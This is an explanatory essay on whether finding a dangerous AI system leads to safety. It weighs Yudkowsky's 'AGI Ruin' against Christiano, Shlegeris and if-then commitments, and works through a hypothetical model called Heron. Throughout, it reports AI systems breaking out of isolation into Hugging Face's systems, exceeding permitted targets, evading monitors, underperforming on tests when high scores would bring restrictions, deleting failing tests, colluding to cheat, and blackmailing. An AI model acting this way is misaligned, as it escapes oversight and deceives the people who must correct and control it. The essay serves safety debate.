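# Whether identifying a dangerous AI system is enough to make it safe

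## What it takes to get from a warning to safety

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, build AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. They test whether a system could, for example, break into protected computer networks or help an amateur make a biological weapon, and whether it stays within its instructions when a task goes badly. Sometimes the tests find a danger that the developer may have no way to fix. Even if the developer withholds the system, a competitor may release one just as capable.

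The value of finding that an AI system is dangerous depends on what follows, and arguments about this often confuse three achievements. Identifying a dangerous system means getting good evidence that this particular system is dangerous, which is more than a general worry about AI. Containing it means limiting what the system or its users can do, without changing the system itself. Correcting it means changing the system, or building its successor, so that the danger is gone.

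OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sorts the company's safeguards in nearly the same way, into monitoring, which detects worrying behaviour; alignment, which makes harmful actions less likely; and security measures, which limit what a system can reach or affect. The match is inexact because monitoring also gives staff a chance to stop a system partway through something harmful. The steps also don't have to come in order, since a cautious developer can isolate every new system before anyone has found anything wrong with it.

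### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A dangerous capability is something a system can do that could cause severe harm, whoever directs it. Misalignment is a system's tendency to act against what its developers intend. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) distinguishes the two when it discusses how people might lose control of an AI system. According to the report, the system would need the ability to undermine control, a propensity to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. A developer can act on each separately. It can change the setting by vetting users or cutting off internet access, and change the propensity by retraining the system. Ability is harder to remove because the same skill usually has legitimate uses.

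Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a case of dangerous capability. In the announcement, quoted by Willison (2026), the company reported that the model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic responded by restricting who could use it. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and other named companies got access for defensive work, along with roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software, and that Anthropic had no plan for a general release. By October, Anthropic had made this arrangement part of a programme with three tiers of access for vetted security professionals (Anthropic, 2026). These restrictions did not imply that the model was faulty, since a version too weak to find the flaws would have been useless to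 the people trying to fix them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the general point that human misuse can begin with a system that works as its makers intended.

OpenAI built a test that gives a model a hard or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. Without the public product's safeguards, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in none. Limiting Sol to approved customers would not have helped much, since an honest customer can trigger the behaviour with an ordinary task that happens to be too hard. The system itself had to change, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes changes at several points in Astra's training, from the mix of data at the start to the grading of behaviour later.

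Zero is impressive, but it comes from one test, which OpenAI designed after a failure it already knew about. The same overview reports that Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers instruct it to. A correction in one model also may not carry over to the next. Later that month, OpenAI declined to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the new agent had not stayed within the scope of its tasks (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*).

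One model can need both treatments. GPT-6 Astra behaved better than Sol, but it was also the first OpenAI model to reach the level of hacking ability that the company calls Critical. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded with isolation, monitoring and stricter refusals for users it had flagged as risky. Refusals belong partly to both treatments, because teaching a model to turn down an attacker's request changes the model but leaves the skill available to anyone who gets around the refusal.

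### From training to release

Misalignment is possible because developers train a model's behaviour rather than writing it line by line. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and its weights, the numbers that determine its output, are adjusted. In post-training, developers refine the model, often by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. They alternate between refining and testing it until it meets their specifications.

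Training can teach an AI system the wrong behavior. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Tests have become less dependable for catching such faults because models increasingly distinguish a test from real use. In some experiments, models scored below their ability after researchers told them that a high score would lead to restrictions. A test that finds no danger is therefore weaker evidence than one that does.

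Once a model is good enough to use, the developer adds software around it, such as filters for harmful requests, and deploys it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers often use the most advanced systems internally first. The developer can then release a system outside the company gradually, to a few chosen groups, through an online service it controls, or to everyone.

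A model can cause harm before its developer releases it. Developers already rely on their strongest models for engineering and AI research, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists misuse, misalignment and security among the risks of that practice. The internal version of a model often has a different configuration from the public one, privileged access to company systems and higher-stakes work, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026). Most legal duties begin only when the model is released outside the company. In July 2026 several OpenAI models under test, chiefly a research model for internal use only, got round the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI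 now requires a model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff use it. For some dangers, declining to release a model therefore comes too late, and the developer has to restrict how it trains, tests and runs the model.

### Promises made in advance

Developers try to decide some of their responses to a warning before they are under pressure to launch. A developer's safety framework is its published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. It sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which stricter safeguards are due. These frameworks are built on if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated protective step if testers find a stated danger.

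Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. OpenAI's 2025 framework required security controls and safeguards for models at the High level, and a halt to further development at the Critical level until the safeguards met a stricter standard. Meta's policy ruled out release at High and called for an end to development at Critical. Most frameworks set their thresholds by capability in weapons, hacking and autonomous action, although several developers added sections on misalignment in 2025.

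In a typical if-then commitment, a developer promises to add tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy a weapon of mass destruction. These measures are all forms of containment, so the developer can keep the promise fully without correcting the model. The developer also judges its own compliance, and there is no established way for an outsider to validate, before release, its decision that the remaining risk is acceptable.

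### One system and all the others

A single AI system is safe when its developer has corrected its dangers, or contained them well enough that severe harm is unlikely. For the world to be safe, the same must be true of every system of similar power, including those whose developers tested them less or not at all.

A warning may not lead to safety, for two reasons. Developers who know of a danger may be unable to remove it, and if they hold the system back, somebody else may still build one like it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that finding the danger therefore changes little.

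Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledge that securing one company's model does not stop others from developing similar capabilities. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, in a passage Willison quoted, warned that such capabilities would soon spread, possibly to actors not committed to deploying them safely. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model chiefly responsible. This had no effect on models outside the company, and OpenAI predicted in the same account that many of them, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable.

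Sienicki and Sienicki express the wider problem as a gap at time *t*, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), where C_AI is what AI systems can do that matters and C_control is the combined capacity of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, restrain and interrupt them. They admit that neither term has an agreed scale, so the formula is shorthand. It is still a useful reminder that control here is a combined capacity, so one developer may handle its own model perfectly and add very little to the total.

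Unilateral restraint is one developer's decision to delay, withhold or stop work without others agreeing to do the same, as when OpenAI paused part of its training in August 2026. Its benefit depends first on the developer's lead, which is the time until another developer has an equally capable system. A long lead gives the developer time to find a correction or to warn the people at risk.

Open-weight models make the rival gap harder to close. Anyone can download their trained parameters, so no one can recall them. Users can strip out the safeguards and run the models unmonitored. A developer that offers its model only as an online service can repair it for every user at once, or switch it off.

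Developers and regulators also weigh a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what would exist anyway, given what other developers do. Suppose existing models put the yearly chance of some disaster at 4%, and a new one would raise it to 4.5%. The marginal risk is half a percentage point, which may look tolerable. Ten such releases, each judged alone, would bring the total to 9%. Bengio and colleagues warn of this kind of accumulation. It is harder to prevent when several developers expect one another to release, because each can correctly call its own contribution small even as the total rises.

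### One invented model, four outcomes

A hypothetical model called Heron writes and repairs software. In testing, when Heron faces a task it cannot finish, it breaks into a neighbouring computer 30% of the time to look for the answer. It has a dangerous capability because it can break in, and it is misaligned because it does so without being told to. Its developer has an eight-month lead over competitors.

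In one version of the story, the developer finds the fault and corrects it. The engineers discover that training had rewarded right answers no matter how Heron got them. They change the grading, train Heron again, and test it on 3,000 impossible tasks that were not used in the new training. Heron does not break into a computer in any of them. This is good evidence that the fix worked, but a clean run of 3,000 independent trials is still compatible with a true rate of about one in a thousand, and the result is weak evidence if Heron behaves differently when it recognises a test. Heron can also still break into a computer when a user asks it to, so the developer must keep containing that capability even after removing the misalignment.

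Suppose the retraining fails and nobody understands why, so the developer contains Heron instead. It runs the model on isolated machines, admits 20 vetted customers and monitors every action. This is expensive; OpenAI estimates that its own monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the monitored activity. Heron itself is as dangerous as before. The arrangement works as long as the isolation holds, the staff respond to alarms and nobody steals the weights, because a thief would have Heron without any of these safeguards.

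A third developer, or the same one under more financial pressure, finds the fault and releases Heron anyway. A competitor is about to launch, and the managers reason that its model is probably no better. They print the 30% figure in the documentation, so identifying the fault has only produced a warning to customers. The developer can still reverse the release after the first serious incident if Heron runs as an online service, but not if it has published the weights.

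In the last version, the developer shelves Heron and stops using it inside the company as well. Eight months later, a rival that never ran the test with impossible tasks finishes and releases an equally capable model with the same fault. Heron itself has harmed no one, and shelving it delayed the release of such a model by eight months. The value of that delay depends on what people did with it. Had the developer published its test, the rival might have found the fault too, and software companies might have fixed some of the holes in their products. If everyone simply waited, the delay only postponed the harm.

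Which of these outcomes is likely depends on whether developers can remove such faults once they find them, and whether they hold back when they cannot. It also depends on how soon rivals catch up and whether one developer's restraint slows them down or speeds them up. These last two factors also affect whether a careful developer should stop alone. If one developer's restraint is not enough, safety depends on whether evidence of danger can make all developers hold back.

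## The view that finding the danger changes little

Yudkowsky set out his argument in *AGI Ruin*, which he posted on the forum LessWrong in June 2022. It lists 43 numbered points on why he expects artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do any mental work a person can, to kill everyone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he works, later put an edited version on its own site and kept the numbering of the technical points.

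In point 26, Yudkowsky supposes that researchers can read an AI system's internal workings and see that it is planning to kill people while it is still too weak to do so. He thinks this would achieve little, because if Google DeepMind refused to run the system, Facebook AI Research would destroy the world two years later. He adds that knowing a medium-strength system is planning to kill us "does not thereby let us build" a stronger one that isn't.

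His bar for success is low. He would accept a powerful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he counts alignment, the work of getting a system to act as its developers intend, as solved if anybody survives. He also thinks the problem is solvable. He writes that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence, an AI far smarter than any human, in six months. But he doubts that they will work out the textbook's contents in time without the chance to fail and try again.

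### The argument, step by step

Point 26 depends on several other points in the list. Together they give this argument:

1. Above some level of ability, running a misaligned system kills everyone, so nobody gets to learn from the failure and try again (technical; point 3).
2. Many of the faults that matter first appear at high levels of ability, and others may come back there after developers have suppressed them in weaker systems (technical; points 12 to 14).
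3. Training a system against a detector of bad intentions removes some of those intentions and makes others harder to detect (technical; point 27).
4. So knowing that a weaker system is dangerous does not by itself let a developer build a stronger one that is safe (technical; point 26).
5. Chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading, so other developers reach the dangerous level soon after the first (competitive; point 4).
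6. A developer that builds only weak systems does nothing to stop the others, and one of them will go ahead (competitive; point 5).
7. So a developer that refuses to run a dangerous system only delays the disaster (competitive; point 26).
8. Finding the danger therefore changes little, unless someone has a system that is both aligned and powerful enough to stop everybody else (both halves; point 6).

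The technical half of this view concerns whether finding a danger leads to a fix, and the competitive half concerns whether a developer that finds no fix can protect anyone by holding back.

Yudkowsky attributes nearly all of the danger to having only one try. His examples of the critical level include a system that can design microscopic machines and has permission to build them, and one that can get onto the internet without permission and pay a person to assemble the parts. He grants that developers can first gather many kinds of information from weaker systems, but says they cannot use a fatal mistake at the critical level to correct the next attempt.

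Point 13 gives an example of a fault that may appear late, in which a system behaves well to deceive the people training it. Yudkowsky guesses that around half of such faults would appear even later. Developers could try to provoke the later faults early, in a laboratory, but they would have to foresee all the dangerous ones and find fixes that still work in a much stronger system. Point 14 is about faults that appear only when a system has a real opportunity. For example, a system may seriously consider killing and replacing its programmers only once it could succeed. Yudkowsky expects training against a toy version of that choice to produce patches that would fail in a superintelligence.

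The effect in point 27 can occur even if the system is not cunning. Suppose a developer trains 1,000 versions of a model, of which 200 have a dangerous fault, and a detector catches 180 of those. The developer discards the 180 and keeps 820, of which 20 are faulty. This reduces the share of faulty versions from 20% to 2.4%, but running the detector again will not find the remaining 20, because it passes all of them. Training a model directly against the detector is riskier than discarding versions, because each adjustment may turn a fault that the detector catches into one that it misses.

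In point 4, Yudkowsky forecasts that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He argues that if all the powerful developers held back together, they would gain time, but increasingly weak ones would still catch up. The one exception he allows is a complete worldwide halt to progress in hardware and software. In point 5, he rejects building only something harmless. A sponge is very safe, he writes, but building one doesn't stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

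The competitive half of the argument does not depend on the technical half. In *The second system problem*, the blogger dynomight imagines a careful person who solves alignment completely and builds an AI that would never hurt anyone. A sloppy neighbour sees how useful it is, builds another without the safety work, and everyone dies.

### Tested before, needed after

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, restated the technical half in a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They divide time into Before, when AI systems are too weak to kill us or to resist correction, and After, when they could do so if they preferred to. Developers need methods that work After, but can safely test them only Before. An online supplement to the book, *A Closer Look at Before and After*, compares this to choosing a dictator. You could make your colleague Bob the mock dictator of a town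 to see whether he abuses power. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could throw him out, so his good behaviour would be little evidence of what he would do with an army.

One obvious reply is to trick a weaker AI into believing that it could take over, and see what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this only tests systems that aren't smart enough to see through the trick. Another is to read the system's thoughts and predict how they would change if it had a real chance to take over. Researchers would then need a theory of how an AI's thinking changes as it grows more capable, and would have to rely on it before anyone had tested it on an AI that had such a chance. The supplement gives the example of Newton's mechanics, which made very accurate predictions for centuries but fails at speeds close to that of light. The only early warnings were small anomalies,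 such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit.

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in May 2026, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). His main example is the Mars Observer, a probe that NASA launched in 1992 at a cost of $813 million. NASA had experience from earlier probes and knew the relevant physics, but it lost contact with the probe three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Most likely, fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during eleven months in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. Yudkowsky agrees that the mission would have failed much sooner without what NASA had learned, but that knowledge was not enough to save it. He expects the step from today's AI systems to superintelligence to bring far bigger surprises than the step from a test chamber to space, and he thinks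 developers understand their models much less well than NASA understood its probe.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that earlier experience removes the problem, but it doesn't show how likely failure is, since space probes sometimes work on the first attempt. Yudkowsky's other main example is the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that Germany bypassed in 1940. In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, one reader pointed out that the German plan was also a single try, and it succeeded. Others noted that both sides accept that developers learn something from weaker systems. The two sides disagree on whether developers learn enough, and a historical analogy can't settle that. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who has debated Yudkowsky for years, expects developers to learn a great deal from ordinary trial and error.

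### From a decisive act to an enforced halt

In 2022, Yudkowsky's solution was a "pivotal act", in which the first developer with a sufficiently powerful system would use it to take a single, very large action that stopped anyone else from building a misaligned one. (MIRI's edited version mostly uses the term "pivotal use".) His stock example was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He did not recommend this, but used it to indicate roughly how powerful the system would have to be.

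The way out is narrow because, according to point 7, a system too weak to be dangerous is also too weak to stop everybody else, and if people could stop them without such a system, they could do it today. So a developer that wants to escape the competition needs a powerful, aligned system, which, according to the technical half, it doesn't know how to build. dynomight finds the same difficulty with a "guardian" AI that would protect people from dangerous ones. Most ways of making the guardian safe, such as limiting its abilities or its access to the world, also make it likely to lose to a rival without those limits. To succeed, the guardian would have to forbid all new AI systems, keep a permanent lead, or turn out to be no weaker for being safe.

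In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 article for TIME, Yudkowsky called for governments to shut down all the large computer clusters and training runs, and to set a ceiling on computing power that would fall as algorithms improved. The book reaches the same conclusion, and its *Resources for Chapter 13* describe a long, global ban on advanced AI development as the only real path forward. The premises had barely changed since 2022, when he saw no way for everyone to retreat to safe, weak systems but allowed a worldwide halt as an exception in point 4.

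*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty by MIRI's governance researchers, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prohibit training runs that use more than 10^24 calculations (FLOP), and would approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24. This limit is low enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that took about four times as much. People could go on using existing models, but nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end AI chips, worth about half a million dollars, outside a monitored facility.

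The treaty would also restrict research, because a limit on computing power weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without permission.

They want a worldwide halt because of competition between developers. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. They want the halt soon because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear. Once someone has trained a dangerous system, governments would also have to control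 who runs it, which takes more intrusive measures than controlling training.

The book's authors think such a halt is enforceable for now. According to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, another of their supplements, a single Dutch company makes a key machine for producing advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. A secret site running 200,000 chips on diesel generators would need about twenty tanker trucks of fuel a day. They warn that enforcement will get harder every month as algorithms improve and chips spread. They also expect some governments to refuse a ban, and *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* calls for strict enforcement against those that do.

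Yudkowsky writes in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026) that if diplomacy failed, the treaty's members should be willing to destroy an illegal data centre with conventional weapons. He rejects violence by individuals, partly because it would not work. He argues that if Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut his company down, Google would replace him, and that if one company disappeared, the others would buy its chips. Closing 5% of AI research would not save 5% of people, he also argues, because everyone would still die, only slightly later.

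### How much follows

In point 26, Yudkowsky writes that a finding "does not thereby" let us build a safe system. This denies that detection is enough but leaves open whether it helps. Some readers have attributed a stronger view to him, which point 26 doesn't establish. When he told the New York Times that anything short of an effective shutdown treaty would be a "sad little consolation prize on the way to death", The Decoder concluded that he considers model testing and interpretability research meaningless.

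A simple formula shows what the stronger conclusion would take. Let *h* be the chance that every developer halts for as long as necessary. If they don't, let *c* be the chance that the leading developer corrects its strongest systems in time, and *d* the chance that this success then keeps others from building a dangerous one. The chance of a safe outcome is

P(safe) = *h* + (1 − *h*) × *c* × *d*.

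Finding the danger changes little only if it barely raises *h*, *c* or *d*. Suppose, for illustration, that *h* is 2%, *c* is 5% and *d* is 50%. The chance of safety is then about 4%. If good detection raised the chance of correction, *c*, to 30%, the total would be about 17%. If it instead persuaded enough governments to raise the chance of a halt, *h*, to 20%, the total would be 22%. Both totals are still low, but they are about four and five times the original chance.

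Yudkowsky can rule out the first improvement only if lessons from weak systems mostly do not carry over to strong ones, and the second only if nobody will stop the other developers, however good the evidence. Neither claim is in point 26. He supports the first in points 12 to 14, where he predicts that many of the problems of superintelligence will not appear naturally in weaker, safe systems, and that early patches will break. He mostly asserts the second. Critics have found similar gaps in the book. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says the authors argue at length for three premises but barely argue for two others that are equally important. A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven.

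MIRI's own treaty fits badly with the strong versions of both claims. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the halt once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems. During the halt, researchers could build only fairly weak systems, so their record would come largely from work on those systems. MIRI must therefore believe that lessons from weak systems can carry over to stronger ones, given enough time and a better theory. That position is reasonable and matches Yudkowsky's remark about the textbook, but it makes the technical claim depend on how well the lessons carry over and how much time researchers have.

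The competitive claim has a similar problem. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for a treaty does not yet exist, but they believe it would if world leaders understood the danger. Catching a system planning to kill people might help leaders understand it more than another book would. The two years that Yudkowsky dismisses in point 26 would also be very useful to anyone trying to negotiate a treaty. On this view, a finding could be very useful to governments even though it is of almost no use to a developer acting alone.

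### What would count against each claim

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay for the AI company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that no evidence could refute the view that AI will kill everyone. Their criticism has some force against the before-and-after argument. Any experiment that people survive took place Before, so Yudkowsky can always reply that After will be different. He has no observations from After either, but the argument's individual premises are easier to test.

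Researchers could test the claim that lessons do not carry over from one model to later ones by taking a correction that works on one model and applying it, unchanged, to much stronger models as they appear. If the correction kept working through several large jumps in ability, and outside testers kept failing to find new kinds of fault, the claim would lose most of its support. So far, a little evidence supports the claim. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed the test of staying within its permitted targets, but its planned successor strayed outside the scope of its tasks.

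The evidence so far for the claim that important faults appear late is mixed. Yudkowsky writes in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that the latest models can usually tell when someone is testing them, and may cheat on a coding test and then hide the traces. Deceiving the developers was his example of a middling fault in point 13, and it has already appeared in systems that cannot kill everyone. Even if half of all faults come after it, they may still appear well before the critical level, while researchers can study them safely. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) list further early signs, such as groups of AI agents at OpenAI that cooperated to cheat on tasks and get internet access. If researchers stopped finding new kinds of fault while abilities kept rising, that would be strong evidence against the claim. A new and serious fault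 in every generation would support it.

Point 27 is the easiest to check. A developer can train a model against one detector and keep a second, which works by a different method, out of the training. If the second detector shows the fault gone as often as the first does, the training has removed it. Yudkowsky is right about any case where the second still detects the fault and the first no longer does.

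The premise that there is only one critical try is much harder to test. Evidence against it would be a system that had a real chance to overpower its operators, tried, and failed, so that people could learn from the attempt. The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't qualify, because nobody thinks those models could have killed everyone.

Two observations would count against the competitive half of this view. The first is that a dangerous capability stayed with a single developer for many years without a treaty to keep it there, since Yudkowsky forecast in point 4 that five more developers would have it within two years. The second is that a developer stopped and published its reasons, and its rivals stopped too. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes something close to this second case, in which one company pauses its training and resumes if the others do not follow.

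## The view that detection makes correction and restraint possible

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, Paul Christiano agrees that powerful AI systems have a good chance of permanently taking control from people, but he thinks researchers can learn a great deal by catching such systems misbehaving early.

Finding that an AI system is dangerous can help in three ways. Researchers can study and repair the fault while the system is too weak to do great harm. The developer gains a reason to stop. Rival developers, governments and other outsiders gain evidence they can act on. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a company might repair a fault that no outsider hears about, or a government might ban a kind of system that nobody knows how to repair.

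### Repairing the fault while the system is weak

Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he rejects the claim that they can learn nothing about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the two claims. He notes that researchers already have small models of alignment failures to work on, and standards for understanding a system's internals that they cannot yet meet. They can therefore try methods and see which ones help, as in other sciences. The accusation is a little unfair, since Yudkowsky grants that developers can learn something from weaker systems.

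In point 13 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky warns of faults that appear only after AI systems have begun to deceive their developers. Christiano answers that researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, he argues, deception will kill everyone before the later faults matter, and if they succeed, they can see and study those faults. He concludes that faults hidden behind deception hardly change the overall odds. That goes too far, because researchers must still repair each later fault in time. If six serious faults appear one after another, and researchers have an 80% chance of repairing each in time, their chance of repairing all six is only 26%.

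He has two further reasons for optimism. The first is that developers train their systems continuously as abilities grow, so foreseeable methods don't require one drastic leap from weak systems to strong ones. He also expects AI to speed up alignment research greatly before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. But he warns that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so even an early finding doesn't force them to solve it before they continue. He thinks this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but the scientific problem only a little harder.

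Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised a similar objection in the discussion of *The Problem* (2025), MIRI's introductory essay on LessWrong. Yudkowsky there compared developers to people raising a dragon in a city. Whatever they learn from the baby dragon has to carry over correctly, the first time, to an adult that can burn the city down. He wrote that it makes no difference whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade.

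Shlegeris replied that the dragon story conflates the level of ability at which AI systems start wanting to kill people or take what they have with the level at which they are able to. He saw no strong argument that these levels are close together, and pointed out that individual humans are clever enough to plot against others but generally not clever enough to overpower humanity. If hostility comes much later than overwhelming ability, people will for a while have very capable AI systems that are not hostile and can help with alignment. If it comes much earlier, people can test ways of removing the hostility, with a good chance of noticing if one fails, because the system is still far less able than they are. People get neither advantage only if the two levels nearly coincide. Shlegeris called his own arguments plausible rather than robust, and said that whether the levels are too close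 depends partly on how fast abilities are rising.

Yudkowsky answered with a hypothetical in which two dozen things change between the stage at which people can watch a system fail and the stage at which its failure kills them. Twelve of these changes show up early in some form, and careful researchers notice them. The researchers imagine another six and look for them. Nobody foresees the other six. If two-thirds of the researchers' solutions survive those six unforeseen changes and one-third fail, everyone dies.

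That conclusion depends on whether all the solutions must survive or only one. If four solutions each have an independent two-thirds chance of surviving, all four survive about 20% of the time, and at least one survives about 99% of the time. The 20% figure applies if each solution deals with a different lethal fault, because all four are then needed. If all four are ways of catching the same fault, one success may be enough to reveal it, as another participant in the discussion argued. The assumption of independence is doubtful, though, because a system that has learned to hide its intentions may get past several detectors for the same reason. Shlegeris also questioned where the two dozen changes came from, since machine learning does not normally produce so many sudden breaks.

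He also doubted that the gap between testing and use is alarming in itself, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The gap is frightening with AI because a hostile system might behave well until it has a real opportunity to do harm. If researchers have already removed the hostility, or can show that it never arose, moving the system to more dangerous conditions becomes much more like shipping the machine to Australia. On this account, early detection is valuable because it lets people settle whether a system is hostile while they can still recover from being wrong.

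Yudkowsky then asked about existing faults. Anthropic's Sonnet models were deleting tests that their code failed instead of fixing the code, and nobody had called a worldwide halt. Shlegeris thought this a poor example of a surprise, because many people, including Yudkowsky, had predicted such cheating for years. A participant cited Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 as evidence that such cheating had become less common even as the models grew more capable. Shlegeris expected that if researchers found remedies that kept working as systems slowly grew, those remedies would probably still work after one more tenfold increase in effective computing power. Yudkowsky replied that only what people actually anticipate counts, not what they could have discovered by looking harder.

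By this stage, much of the dispute was about how developers behave. Shlegeris said that AI companies would probably be wildly more reckless than the careful researchers in his argument. Yudkowsky allowed that if the optimists were right about the science and wrong only about society, there might be a less drastic remedy than a worldwide shutdown, such as a few more years of testing, but he doubted that extra years would help. Shlegeris had the stronger case on the narrower question, since the dragon story gives no reason to think that the two levels of ability coincide, but this doesn't show that developers would use the interval well.

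One critic of MIRI's essay *The Problem* estimated that three years with AI systems of roughly human ability would make a takeover about a third as likely. A defender of the essay replied that people who plan to make the most of such a period are too confident about what it will look like. That warning is fair, but it applies equally to confident predictions that the period will be useless.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the fullest account of what experiments on a weak system could involve. He accepts that no one can safely test how an AI behaves when it has a real chance to take over. But AI behaviour is much easier to study than human behaviour, because researchers can run experiments on a model that psychologists can't run on a person. If a model blackmails someone in a safe test, researchers can put it through a huge range of similar situations, isolate what triggers the blackmail,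 and repeat the tests after each change to its training.

Carlsmith also describes a problem that developers can detect but struggle to fix. Developers want their models to refuse harmful requests however cleverly users phrase them. The models are capable of refusing, developers can tell when they don't, and the tests are safe to run, but developers still find it very hard to get reliable refusals. He adds that fewer tests remain safe as systems become more capable, so developers can run fewer useful experiments when they need more of them.

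### A reason for the developer to stop

An if-then commitment gives a developer a reason to stop if it finds a fault it cannot repair. The idea took shape in 2023 among people who wanted developers to say in advance when they would stop. That September, the evaluation group ARC Evals, now called METR, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a week after the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) took effect. METR credited Christiano with much of the intellectual content and thanked Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, for help with the framing. In 2024, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and their co-authors recommended if-then commitments in the journal *Science*.

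METR thinks a good policy should state which capabilities would make further scaling unsafe, what protections would make it safe again, and how the developer will test for early signs of those capabilities. The developer should also say whether it is prepared to pause, and should let others verify that it keeps its commitments. For some capabilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, METR expects adequate protection might require major scientific advances, in which case a policy might require an indefinite pause.

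Karnofsky works through an example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). The trigger is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. This person has a college education, around $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If a model can do this, the developer may release it only where even a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A developer that can't meet these conditions should not even keep the model, and will probably have to pause development when the warning signs appear.

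Nobody can safely test whether a model could help someone build a real biological weapon, so testers use easier tasks. A model that can't answer the relevant biology questions is unlikely to be a good adviser on weapons, but it may answer them well and still be some way from having the dangerous capability. Karnofsky therefore suggests acting when tests show that a model is close to the capability, without waiting for proof that it has it. This gives the developer time to prepare but leads to some false alarms.

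Such a promise is attractive because people who disagree about the risk can still agree on it. Those who think the dangerous capability is decades away expect to pay only for a few tests, while those who think it is a year away expect strong protections within the year. If tests find the capability, both sides have already accepted the response. The promise also gives managers a reason to invest in security early, since a company without adequate protections will have to stop.

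Critics doubt that the agreed trigger will stay fixed. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks what commitments people would have written in 2020, and suggests they would have included a pause if an AI appeared deceptive or pretended to be aligned. Models have since done such things, and development has continued. One sceptic of the Science proposal in *There Is a Solution to AI’s Existential Risk Problem* asked whether the plan was to race to the brink and hope to stop there. Both objections are strongest against vague triggers. A written threshold with a named test is harder to forget than a general sense of alarm, although the company that set it can still change it.

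Competition creates another difficulty. Karnofsky suggests that early voluntary commitments include an escape clause, which would release a developer if somebody who had made no such commitment was close to building a more capable model. Otherwise, careful developers would fall behind and careless ones would set the pace. But the clause would release developers in a situation that Yudkowsky considers normal. METR's version has stricter conditions. A developer that goes ahead must first have exhausted other ways of preventing the danger, including pressing hard for regulation, and must tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work is no longer safe. That admission would be strong evidence for a government, so the commitment might do some good even if the developer doesn't keep it.

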